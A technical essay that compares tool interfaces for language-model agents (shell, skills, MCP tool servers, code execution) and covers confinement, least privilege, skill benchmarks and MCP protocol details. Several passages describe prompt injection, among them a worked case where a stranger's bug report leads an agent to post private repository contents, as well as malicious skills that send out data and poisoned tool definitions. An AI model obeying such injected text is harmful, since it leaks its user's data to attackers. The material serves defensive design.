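# Designing tool interfaces for language-model agents: skills, tool servers and protocols compared

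## What a tool interface is and how to judge one

A language model on its own produces text. To read a file, send an email or change a database record, it needs other software to do the work. A tool interface is the means by which the model requests that work and receives the result. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action through the tool interface, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. This program is called the harness, or "scaffolding" in some papers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as the language model plus the harness, which builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of state.

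Whoever writes the harness has a lot of freedom in what to offer the model. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that the number of tools the model could call ranged from 0 (in Aider, where the human user does all the navigating) to 37. Yet every agent that gives the model some autonomy has tools for reading, searching, editing and running code. Since very different interfaces can have much the same effects, someone choosing one needs to know what difference the form of the interface makes.

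### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. Suppose the user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tool definitions, a note on permissions and the current folder, and the user's request. Each tool definition has a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. Codex's basic tool, `shell`, is described as running a command and returning the output, and its schema has fields for the command, the folder and a time limit.

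The model first outputs a request to call `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. This request is only text, and nothing happens until the harness runs the command. The harness then appends the request and the file's text to the prompt and sends it all back to the model, which can now request an edit in the same way. The loop repeats until the model writes an ordinary message to the user, such as a note that the diagram is in place, instead of another call. Seven of Rombaut's 13 agents use a plain loop like this as their main control structure, and the others range from fixed pipelines to tree search.

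Everything in the loop has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, input and output together. Every result takes up room there, and so does every tool definition, even if the model never uses the tool. An agent can make hundreds of calls to answer one message, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

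Tool results also enter the same stream of text as the instructions. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem this causes. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence that told it to drop the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. The damage in that case was a bad translation, but a model with tools can turn the same mistake into an action. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023), which introduced a standard way for developers to connect tools, warned that untrusted data in a tool's output could make the model take unintended actions. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user before any step with real-world impact, such as sending an email or buying something.

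### One request in four forms

A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a shared code repository. Other people can review the changes before the merge. Say an agent has fixed a login bug on a branch called `fix-login`, and the user wants a pull request on GitHub.

With a command-line interface, the model requests one shell call, such as `gh pr create --head fix-login --title "Fix login timeout" --body "..."`. `gh` is GitHub's own program, which human developers also use, and it uses whatever login the user has stored on the machine. The prompt contains only one tool definition, for the shell. Information about how to use `gh` comes from the model's training or the program's help text. Because the shell definition covers every program on the machine, it keeps the prompt short but gives the model very broad access.

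A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and optional scripts and documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a design in which the prompt at first holds only each skill's name and description, and the agent opens the rest when a task seems to call for it. A pull-request skill might tell the agent to run the tests, link the bug report and follow the team's template for the description. The agent would then run the same `gh` command as before. The skill supplies only instructions, so the agent still needs a shell or some other tool to act on them. Skills can still do harm, because the agent can run a script from the folder without reading it, and Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may direct the agent to send data out.

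A tool server is a separate process that provides tools to the harness over a protocol, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP). To open a pull request, for example, the model might use a tool called `create_pull_request`, which has fields for the repository, branch, title and description. The model fills in the fields, the harness forwards them to the server, and the server contacts GitHub and returns the address of the new pull request. The server can hold the GitHub credential so that the agent never handles it. It can also omit operations such as deleting a repository, though this achieves little if the agent also has a shell and a stored GitHub login.

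Under a code-execution interface, the agent writes a short program and the harness runs it:

```
issue = github.get_issue("shop", 212)
pr = github.create_pull_request("shop", head="fix-login",
         title="Fix: " + issue.title, body=issue.summary)
print(pr.url)
```

Two tools run, but only the printed address returns to the context window. The bug report passes from one tool to the other without the model reading it. This has no benefit for a single call, but it helps when a task chains many calls or moves a lot of data. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* notes that running the agent's code requires a secure environment with sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need.

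### How the forms arrived

The shell is decades older than language models. OpenAI released function calling on 13 June 2023. Developers could describe functions to a model in a standard schema, and OpenAI had trained the models to detect when a function was needed and reply with suitable arguments. The developer's code then ran the function and passed the result back (Willison, 2023). Each application still needed its own connector for each service.

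Anthropic published MCP on 25 November 2024 to replace those separate connectors with one protocol. It also released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Willison (2024) wrote that in this first version, the Claude desktop app started the servers as processes and exchanged messages with them. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Anthropic donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation that December.

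By then developers were connecting agents to so many servers that tool definitions were taking up too much of the context window. Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 and its code-execution proposal on 4 November. In response to the proposal, Willison (2025) wrote that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents altogether, because command-line programs did the same jobs better. Skills became an open standard on 18 December 2025. According to an Anthropic product manager interviewed in VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard*, Microsoft had already adopted skills in VS Code and GitHub, as had coding agents such as Cursor and Goose.

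The newer forms are mostly built on the older ones. In the Codex prompt that Bolin prints, a weather tool from an MCP server appears in the same list as the shell, in the same format, and the model calls both the same way.

### Four criteria

Confinement is the set of limits on an agent that software outside the model enforces, even if the model tries to exceed them. A fair test of a limit is to imagine the worst call the model could write and work out what would happen. A rule on GitHub's side that rejects pushes to the main branch passes this test, but a line in a skill telling the agent never to push there fails it, because the model can ignore the line. The agent's authority is every effect it can still cause within all these limits using the permissions it holds, directly or through other programs, regardless of what it intends.

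Security covers how other people could turn the interface against its user, how often such attacks work, and what stops them. It overlaps with confinement, but an interface can be strong on one and weak on the other. If an agent can only read one public folder, it can do little damage even when it follows every injected instruction. But an agent can resist every attack and still delete the wrong directory by mistake.

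Capability expansion is what the interface lets the agent do that it couldn't do before, or couldn't do reliably or efficiently. It makes confinement harder, because an agent that is allowed to open pull requests can also open bad ones.

The fourth criterion, understanding of mechanism, is how much the agent can know about what a tool does when it runs. An agent with a shell can read a program's help text and sometimes its source. With a remote server, it may have only the tool's definition, and the tool is opaque if the agent can't learn its behaviour from that. For example, the agent may not be able to tell from a one-line description whether `create_pull_request` emails the reviewers or starts an automated build that costs money.

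"Capability" in the third criterion has its everyday meaning, an ability. Security engineers have long used the word in another sense. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named in it. "Capability token" is a safer name for the ticket, because an agent can gain a capability in the engineers' sense and be able to do much less, as happens when one narrow token replaces a full login.

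### Confinement and least privilege

The first two criteria come from problems that operating-system designers were working on in the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the data can't reach the program's owner. Even if the system blocks unauthorised access to files, the program could write to a file that its owner will collect later, hide the information in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can read the message from changes in the system's performance. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel. He called the bill a legitimate channel because the program is allowed to use it. A pull request is also a legitimate channel, because an agent that is allowed to open one can put anything it has read into the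 description.

Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a confined program can call a program that the customer doesn't trust only if that second program is confined as well. He proposed it because he thought a stricter rule, which prevents leaks by forbidding calls to any other program, was quite impractical. Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. By Lampson's rule, a user who adds a server must either trust it or confine it separately. Lampson was concerned with leaks, but agents can also delete data and spend money.

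In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection. The one people still cite most is least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is to list what a program may do instead of what it may not. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions, such as a harness's list of dangerous shell commands to block, lets something through, and perhaps nobody notices.

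Applying least privilege requires knowing what the job is. People value general-purpose agents partly because they can give them tasks nobody planned for, and those tasks have no obvious smallest set of privileges. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and it seems right to apply them that way here.

### The confused deputy

The confused deputy gets its name from a nearly true story in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that could write debugging output to a file the user chose. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could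 write to that directory and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy couldn't find a faulty line of code. He thought the trouble was that the compiler carried authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and couldn't express which it was using for a given file. His colleagues added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Capability tokens handled the problem more cleanly. The operators give the compiler a token for the statistics file, the user gives it a token for the output file, and it writes to each by presenting the matching token. A user who has no token for the billing file can't give the compiler one. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, attribute the benefit to the token both naming a resource and authorising its use. Under access control lists, which record who may use each file, a program can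 name a file on one party's behalf and open it with another party's permission.

Suppose an agent holds a user's GitHub login, which gives it access to a public project and a private repository. The user asks it to go through new bug reports on the public project and answer the easy ones. Anyone can file a report there, and a stranger files one asking for the reply to include material from the private repository. If the model treats that text as an instruction, it requests two calls, one to read the private file and one to post a public comment. GitHub checks the login each time and correctly allows both calls, because the user is permitted to do both. The stranger, who had no access to the private file, can now read it because the agent acted with the user's authority.

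The problem is harder to fix in an agent than it was in the compiler. Separate pieces of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could specify which authority each should use. An agent's context window holds both the user's request and the stranger's report, and asking the model to keep track of whose wishes it is serving relies on the same judgement that the injected text has already misled.

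Giving the agent a capability token for the public project's bug reports instead of the full login would have stopped this theft. The stranger's text could still name the private repository, but the agent could not open it. The stranger could still get the agent to post nonsense or close other people's reports, because the token allows that. Some tasks also need access to both the public reports and the private repository, such as answering a public question that depends on the private code. An agent that holds tokens for both is a confused deputy again.

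## Writing a procedure down as a skill

An agent that can run `gh` can open a pull request, but it has to be told that a particular team runs the tests first and links the bug report. The user could type this into every request, or someone could write it down once as a skill. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the manual for skills in the coding agent Claude Code, recommends making a skill after repeatedly pasting the same checklist into the chat.

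### The folder and the file

The Agent Skills standard's *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md, which starts with a short header in YAML (a plain format for named values) and continues with instructions in Markdown. The header must include a `name` and a `description`. The name must match the folder's name and can have up to 64 characters, all lowercase letters, digits or hyphens. The description covers what the skill does and when to use it, in up to 1,024 characters. By convention, programs go into a subfolder called `scripts`, longer documents into `references`, and templates and data into `assets`.

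A skill for the team's pull requests could have this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: open-pull-request
description: Opens a GitHub pull request the way this team does it.
  Use when the user asks to open, submit or prepare a pull request.
---

1. Run scripts/run_tests.sh. If a test fails, stop and report it.
2. Find the bug report that this branch fixes. If you can't, ask.
3. If the branch changes the database layout, read
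   references/migrations.md before going on.
4. Fill in assets/description.md and link the bug report in it.
5. Run gh pr create with that text as the description.
```

The instructions can take any form, though the standard recommends fewer than 500 lines. The second sentence of the description helps the model decide whether to open the file. A description such as "Helps with GitHub" would give the model little information for that decision.

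### Staged loading

The agent reads a skill in stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. Anthropic illustrates this with a skill for filling in PDF forms. Without the skill, Claude could understand PDFs but had limited ability to change them.

When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt. If the user then asks Claude to fill in a PDF form, Claude identifies the PDF skill as relevant and uses the shell to read its `SKILL.md`. This file covers PDFs in general and mentions two more files, `reference.md` and `forms.md`. Claude reads only `forms.md`, since the task involves a form. The skill's folder also has a Python script that lists the fields in a PDF form. Claude runs the script and gets back only the list, so neither the code nor the PDF takes up room in the context window.

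The model decides what to open at each stage. Most harnesses have no keyword rule that triggers a skill, according to *How to add skills support to your agent*, Agent Skills' guide for developers. Some let the model open SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool. Others give it a special tool that takes a skill's name, which lets the harness ask for the user's consent and log which skills the model loads. Users can usually start a skill themselves by typing its name.

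Only the first stage uses tokens in every session. The specification puts a name and description at about 100 tokens, so 100 installed skills take up about 10,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. The developers' guide gives 50 to 100 tokens per skill, or 5,000 to 10,000 for 100 skills. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@Skills*, measured 50 to 280 tokens per skill on one working machine. At the top of that range, 100 skills would take up 28,000 tokens, although the 18 skills on that machine took up only 1,500 to 2,000 in total. By comparison, loading 100 complete SKILL.md files at the recommended maximum of 5,000 tokens each would take up 500,000.

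Ten thousand tokens is 1% of a million-token context window and 5% of a 200,000-token one. By default, Claude Code gives the whole list of skill descriptions about 1% of the window. In a 200,000-token window, that fits about 20 descriptions of 100 tokens each, and the harness drops what doesn't fit.

### What the standard leaves to the host

The standard defines a file format, but most of what happens when an agent acts on the file depends on the host, the product whose harness loads the skill. The standard has no rules for keeping skills apart, so two loaded skills normally share one context window, and the agent can follow either one's instructions with whatever files and logins it has. The standard also has no field for credentials. A skill that needs a GitHub login relies on the one the agent already uses, and installing the skill doesn't in itself add to the agent's authority. The free-text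 `compatibility` field can mention that a skill needs network access, but Claude Code doesn't act on it.

The standard doesn't require a sandbox for scripts, and hosts treat them differently. In Microsoft's agent framework, scripts from a skill folder run only if the developer has supplied a component to run them. Solace's Agent Mesh replaces the `scripts` folder with one for tools, which run in a sandbox with time limits. The same skill's script may therefore run with all the user's permissions on one host and not run at all on another.

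The optional `allowed-tools` field approves the listed tools in advance but doesn't block any others. It is experimental in the Agent Skills standard, and support varies between hosts. Claude Code skips the permission prompt for the listed tools until the user's next message. All other tools stay available under the usual permission settings, so a skill that lists only a file-reading tool can still lead the agent to edit files. Claude Code applies the field even in an unattended run in a folder that the user has never marked as trusted, and Anthropic advises users to check the field in any repository's skills before starting a run there. A Chinese-language copy of Anthropic's own documentation mistakenly recommends `allowed-tools` for read-only skills, on the grounds that Claude can then use no other tools.

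Claude Code's `disallowed-tools` field takes the listed tools away from the model while the skill is active. This is a weak form of confinement because it begins only when the skill loads and ends with the user's next message, and an agent that loses its file-editing tool can still edit files through a shell. The field isn't part of the standard, and claude.ai rejects an uploaded skill that contains it. A lasting limit belongs in the harness's permission settings.

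Where a skill must be installed also depends on the agent. Yin and colleagues counted 54 project folders for skills across 75 coding agents, even though the file format is the same. Nineteen of the agents use `.agents/skills`. Claude Code looks in `.claude/skills`, both in the project and in the user's home folder, and also loads skills from plugins, an employer's central settings and the user's claude.ai account. Its cloud sessions don't have access to the home folder, so a scheduled task that works on a laptop may fail in the cloud because the skill is missing. Products also group skills with other extensions in different ways. A plugin in Claude Code can contain skills, the Codex app shows plugins and skills side by side, and Cursor treats skills as one of seven kinds of extension.

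Hosts even differ in which skill they run when two have the same name. The Agent Skills guide describes it as a universal convention that a project's skill overrides the user's own, but Claude Code does the opposite. If a team commits a new `deploy` skill to its repository, a member who already has a personal `deploy` skill will keep running the old procedure in Claude Code, while a colleague whose host follows the convention will run the new one.

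### How much skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with a container to work in, skills written by experts in the field, and a program that checks the result. Agents attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. Across 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them.

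All 18 pairings improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Natural-science tasks gained 28.8 points and mathematical ones 9.7, which fits the idea that skills help most with procedures that were rare in the models' training. Results also varied by harness: with the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 61.2% of attempts in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see. The organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also screened out skills that gave away answers, but Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that some of the remaining skills come close to doing so. For example, one task is to find the days on which certain US rivers flooded. Its three skills identify the service to call for water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds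 and include code for counting the days.

Liu and colleagues then made the conditions more realistic one step at a time, using 84 of the tasks with three attempts at each. In the later steps the agent had to search a collection of about 34,000 public skills and pick five.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
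| Expert skills, free to choose | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Expert skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Search of public skills and the expert ones | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Search of public skills only | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

With public skills alone, Claude scored 3 points higher than with no skills, a difference of about eight of its 252 attempts. Qwen3.5 and a third model, Kimi K2.5, did slightly worse than with no skills.

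Part of the loss came from skills the agent never opened. When Claude was free to choose, it loaded all the expert skills in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when distractors were added. Li and colleagues concluded from their own logs that finding the skill is usually not the bottleneck. But they counted a skill as found if the agent opened any of the task's skills, and they added no distractors, so both results can be right. Opening a skill also isn't enough by itself. Kimi opened at least one in 86% of runs, and ordering it to load them all brought no improvement.

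Public skills look somewhat better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work that was not designed around skills. Claude's success rate rose from 57.7% to 61.4% when it could search the collection, and to 65.5% when it first tried the task and then adapted the skills it had found. Adapting skills this way takes an extra pass through every task, and it worked poorly when the search found nothing relevant.

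### Skills that models write themselves

On SkillsBench, agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. In the first version of the benchmark, they scored 1.3 points lower, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. In the updated version, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower on the three pairings that Li and colleagues tested. One session examined the task and wrote a skill, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill to help it.

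An audit of some of these runs found that much of the trouble had little to do with how well the skills were written. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never looked at the skill in the second session. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the attempt before work on the task had produced anything. Some skills were also wrong. One required a unit conversion that changed the answer by a factor of 1,000, although the organisers later changed the check to accept that reading of the data. The result is therefore weak evidence that models can't write good skills.

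*Skill∞* (2026) gives a more useful comparison. On SkillsBench, its agent passed 45.5% of the time with no skill, 42.9% with a skill it had written itself, 56.4% with one written by human experts and 60.7% with one optimised by an automatic process. The agent's first drafts didn't help, but the optimised skills did better than the experts'. These figures can't be combined with those of Li and colleagues because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) documents. The agents also wrote each skill for a task they had already been given. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, this doesn't test whether a model can write a reusable library before it knows what the tasks will be.

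Models do better when they save a procedure that has already worked. In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 126 tasks that repeat a pattern, such as analysing the history of five code repositories in turn. Their "skills" are pieces of code that call several tools in order, with no SKILL.md. The agent works through the first case with ordinary tool calls, saves the successful sequence as a function and runs that function on the remaining cases. A checker rejects code that doesn't parse or that returns mostly empty values.

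With saved functions, GPT-5.2 solved 114 tasks instead of 109 and used 79% fewer tokens on the tasks it solved both ways. MiniMax-M2.1 used only 11% fewer, and any model would save less on work with less repetition. When Chen and colleagues let saved functions call one another, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%. In one failure, a low-level function returned a blank for a rare dog breed, and every function built on it crashed. Token use also depended on which model wrote the functions. On eight hard tasks, functions written by Claude reduced token use by 54% to 81% for each of four models. With functions written by MiniMax, token use ranged from 18% lower to 48% higher.

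This suggests asking an agent to write a skill after it has done the job, when it has commands that worked and mistakes to record. Anthropic recommends the same. Claude Code has a built-in skill for one common case, which gets the user's application running from a clean start and saves the steps that succeeded.

### How skills fail and how an author can tell

If the model doesn't open a skill when it should, no error message appears, and the agent does the job without it, perhaps badly. An author can catch this by running a dozen real requests and checking the log to see whether the agent read SKILL.md. The author can then rerun the failures with the skill started by name. If they now succeed, the description needs work, and if they still fail, the instructions need work. The file itself may also be broken. If Claude Code can't parse a header, it loads the skill as though the header were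 empty, and it ignores misspelt field names without a warning.

Having many skills installed probably makes misses more common. Yin and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 skills can trigger reliably, but they infer this from studies of other kinds of instruction and didn't measure it. They also work on a product marketed as installing fewer skills. The drop that Liu and colleagues measured is better evidence, and their agent had only five skills to choose from.

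Authors who worry that a skill won't load when it's needed tend to write longer descriptions, with many instructions to use the skill whenever a certain word comes up. Yin and colleagues found about 150 words of such conditions in the main skill from the payments company Stripe. These descriptions are likely to make a skill load when it shouldn't, so the test set also needs requests that resemble the skill's job but fall outside it. For an action such as deploying to production, the author can set the `disable-model-invocation` field in Claude Code, which blocks the model from starting the skill unless the user asks for it.

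A skill can load at the right moment and still make the agent's work worse. On 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, agents did worse with skills than without. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 attempts, which could be chance. The logs are more informative than the scores. In some runs the skill led the agent to use an elaborate method when a simple one would do, and in others it replaced a better approach that the model would have taken on its own. Agents must also be run without the skill to detect these problems. Li and colleagues suggest that skill authors state when a skill doesn't apply and include a simpler method to fall back on.

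Instructions go stale when the service, the codebase or the model changes. Claude Code has a command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, that makes Claude search the user's skills for outdated or conflicting instructions. It may well miss a change in an outside service, because the old instruction still looks correct. Repeating the test requests periodically, and after each change of model, is a better check. Running them without the skill as well shows whether a newer model still needs it.

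Long sessions cause a similar problem even when the file is up to date. When Claude Code summarises a conversation that has grown too long, it restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill in use, starting with the most recent, up to 25,000 tokens in all. Five long skills can fill that limit, and older skills are then dropped. As a result, an agent may follow a rule for an hour and then stop. Rules that must last belong near the top of the file.

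Skills can also contradict each other. For example, one might require a single commit for all changes while another requires separate commits. On SkillsBench, skills raised scores by 10.1 points on tasks that came with four or more of them, and by 18 to 19 points on tasks with fewer. Li and colleagues suspect that conflicting guidance explains the smaller gain, though the tasks themselves also differed. A skill's author can check for a conflict by running the same request with each skill alone and then with both. If the result is worse only with both, the author needs to read the two files side by side.

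## Putting a service behind a tool server

The pull-request skill works only where the agent has `gh`, a shell and a stored GitHub login. That suits a developer's laptop, but it suits a company less well if its staff use agents from a browser or if it wants to decide in one place which operations an agent can request. A tool server moves the credential and the code that uses it into a separate process. In *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*, Haldar describes a common pattern in which one team runs the company's official MCP servers and other teams build agents that call them.

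### Host, client and server

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the harness the host. For each server the user connects, the host creates a client that exchanges messages only with that server. An agent connected to GitHub, a calendar and a customer database therefore has three clients inside one harness. The host keeps the conversation, runs the model and handles the user's consent. A server receives the arguments of the calls it carries out, but it can't read the whole conversation or see into the other servers.

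This separation applies to the processes, but results from all three servers share the model's context window. The model can therefore copy a customer's phone number from a database result into a calendar entry. The user may have connected both servers for this purpose, but hostile text in one server's result can also exploit the model's ability to move data between servers.

MCP has two standard transports. With stdio (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026), the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, writes each request to the server's standard input as one line of JSON, and reads the replies from its standard output. The server takes its credentials from the environment, for example from a variable that holds a GitHub token. Although the server is a separate process, by default it has the same access to files as any other program the user runs.

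Under Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently, usually on a remote machine, and can handle many clients. The client sends each message as an HTTP POST to a single address. The server replies with one JSON object, or with a stream that can include progress updates before the final result.

An HTTP server can also run on the user's own machine, where hostile websites may be able to reach it. In a DNS rebinding attack, a website points its own domain name at the user's machine, so the browser lets the site's scripts talk to the local server. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires servers to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website a browser request came from. The official Ruby library didn't make this check before version 0.23.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63118* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A malicious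 web page could therefore call the tools of a local server built with an earlier version.

### One tool and one call

A client finds out what a server offers by sending a `tools/list` request. The reply contains a list of tool definitions. In the version of MCP dated 28 July 2026, one of them could look like this:

```
{
  "name": "create_pull_request",
  "description": "Opens a pull request, emails the reviewers
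                  and starts the automated tests.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "repo":  { "type": "string", "description": "Repository name" },
      "head":  { "type": "string", "description": "Branch with the changes" },
      "title": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["repo", "head", "title"]
  }
}
```

(The description would be a single line in practice.) When the model requests this tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request:

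```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_pull_request

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_pull_request",
    "arguments": { "repo": "shop", "head": "fix-login",
                   "title": "Fix login timeout" },
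    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server opens the pull request and replies:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Opened pull request 348 in shop." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

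The harness adds the access token, which has no reason to enter the context window.

A failed call can produce two kinds of error. If the request itself is faulty, for instance because it names a tool the server doesn't have, the server returns a protocol error, which the model can rarely fix. If the tool fails, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in the text. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients pass these explanations to the model so that it can correct itself. An explanation such as "No branch called fix-login; did you mean fix-login-2?" is much more useful to the model than "Invalid input".

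A definition can also include an output schema, which helps programs that process the result, and annotations, which describe how the tool behaves. The client must treat annotations as untrusted unless it trusts the server, since a server can label a destructive tool as harmless. Tool names need to be unique only within one server. If two servers both offer `search`, the harness has to distinguish the two tools, usually with a prefix. It shouldn't take the prefix from the name a server reports for itself, because the protocol doesn't verify these names, as Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) notes.

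### What changed in July 2026

In earlier versions of MCP, a client and a server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and a set of features. Over HTTP, the server could then open a session and keep a record of what had happened in it. An operator running ten copies of a server had to route each client back to the copy that held its session, or give all ten shared storage.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the handshake and the session. Each request now includes its protocol version and the client's capabilities, as in the `_meta` block above, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can check in advance what a server supports by calling `server/discover`, which every server must offer.

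The tool list must not change as a side effect of other requests on the connection, so a server can no longer reveal more tools after the agent calls something like `open_project`. The list may still depend on the user's permissions. For example, a server can leave out `merge_pull_request` for a user who isn't allowed to merge.

Work that spans several calls now needs an explicit handle. In the specification's example, a tool called `create_basket` returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes it to `add_item` with each product. In its release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported, without giving measurements, that this works better than state hidden in the connection because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools. The model may lose a handle when the harness shortens a long history. The specification advises servers to state a handle's lifetime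 in the description of the tool that creates it, and to return a clear error once the handle has expired.

On a server with logins, a handle is only a name, even though it looks like a capability token, so the server should check on every call that this user may use this basket. On a server without logins, anyone who knows the handle can use it, so it has to be hard to guess and short-lived. Even then, the handle passes through the context window, where injected text could lead the model to send it somewhere else.

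The new rules also change how a server asks the user a question in the middle of a call. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, explains that the server used to send the client a request while the original call stayed open. Now, if `create_pull_request` needs the user's confirmation because the branch changes the payment code, the server returns a result of type `input_required`. This contains the question and, if needed, a string called `requestState` that records the server's progress. The first request then ends, and the client puts the question to the user and sends the original call again with a new `id`, the answer and the unchanged string. The database company Supabase gives two uses for this: confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data.

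Because the `requestState` string passes through the client, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to assume an attacker may have altered it. If the string affects access, the server must protect it cryptographically. Tying it to one user, one request and a short expiry limits reuse but doesn't guarantee that it works only once. A server that needs that guarantee has to keep its own record.

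The server cannot verify that a human answered the confirmation request, since the harness could have filled in the answer. The server is also not allowed to ask unless the client has declared that it supports such questions, so a tool that depends on confirmation should refuse to run on clients without that support.

Retries can also make a tool do the same work twice. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* cites May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, which means that sending a request twice has the same effect as sending it once. The July version makes this more pressing because a client can no longer resume a broken reply stream and has to send the call again as a new request. If the tool had already posted a comment, it may post a second one. A designer can prevent this by adding an argument that identifies the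 job and having the server ignore repeats.

The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers are for gateways, the programs through which a company routes its network traffic. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that a gateway previously had to parse the body of a request to find which tool it called. Now it can allow `list_issues` and block `delete_repository` by reading a header, and this limit holds whatever the model writes. The server must reject a request whose headers and body don't match. Rules based on tool names can't distinguish between different uses of the same tool. For example, the name `execute_sql` doesn't show whether a call reads a table or deletes it. Servers can also have clients copy selected arguments, such as a database region, into headers, but shouldn't do so with passwords or personal data, because every intermediary can read the headers.

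Clients can now cache tool lists. Each reply to `tools/list` includes `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds the client may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope`, which sets whether a cache may share the list between users. If the list depends on the user's permissions, the server needs to set `cacheScope` to `private`, or one user may see another's list. The official Python library defaults to zero milliseconds and private, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, so a designer who wants caching has to turn it on. The specification also recommends listing tools in the same order every time. Model providers charge less for the start of a prompt if they have processed the identical text before, and changing the order of the tool definitions would lose that discount.

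The freshness period is a hint, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows a server to change its tools before the period ends. Ronacher (2025), in *Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts*, complains that servers change their definitions at will. The server for Sentry, an error-tracking service, once switched its query syntax to natural language. This helped an agent reading the new definition, but Ronacher had written separate instructions for the old syntax, which hindered the agent until Ronacher noticed. The standard fields of a definition don't include a version number. A server should notify clients when its tool list changes, but only those that have opened a stream for such notices. Anyone who writes a skill around a server's tools should therefore save a copy of the definitions and compare it with the live ones. This would also catch a server that swaps in a poisoned definition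 after the user's approval.

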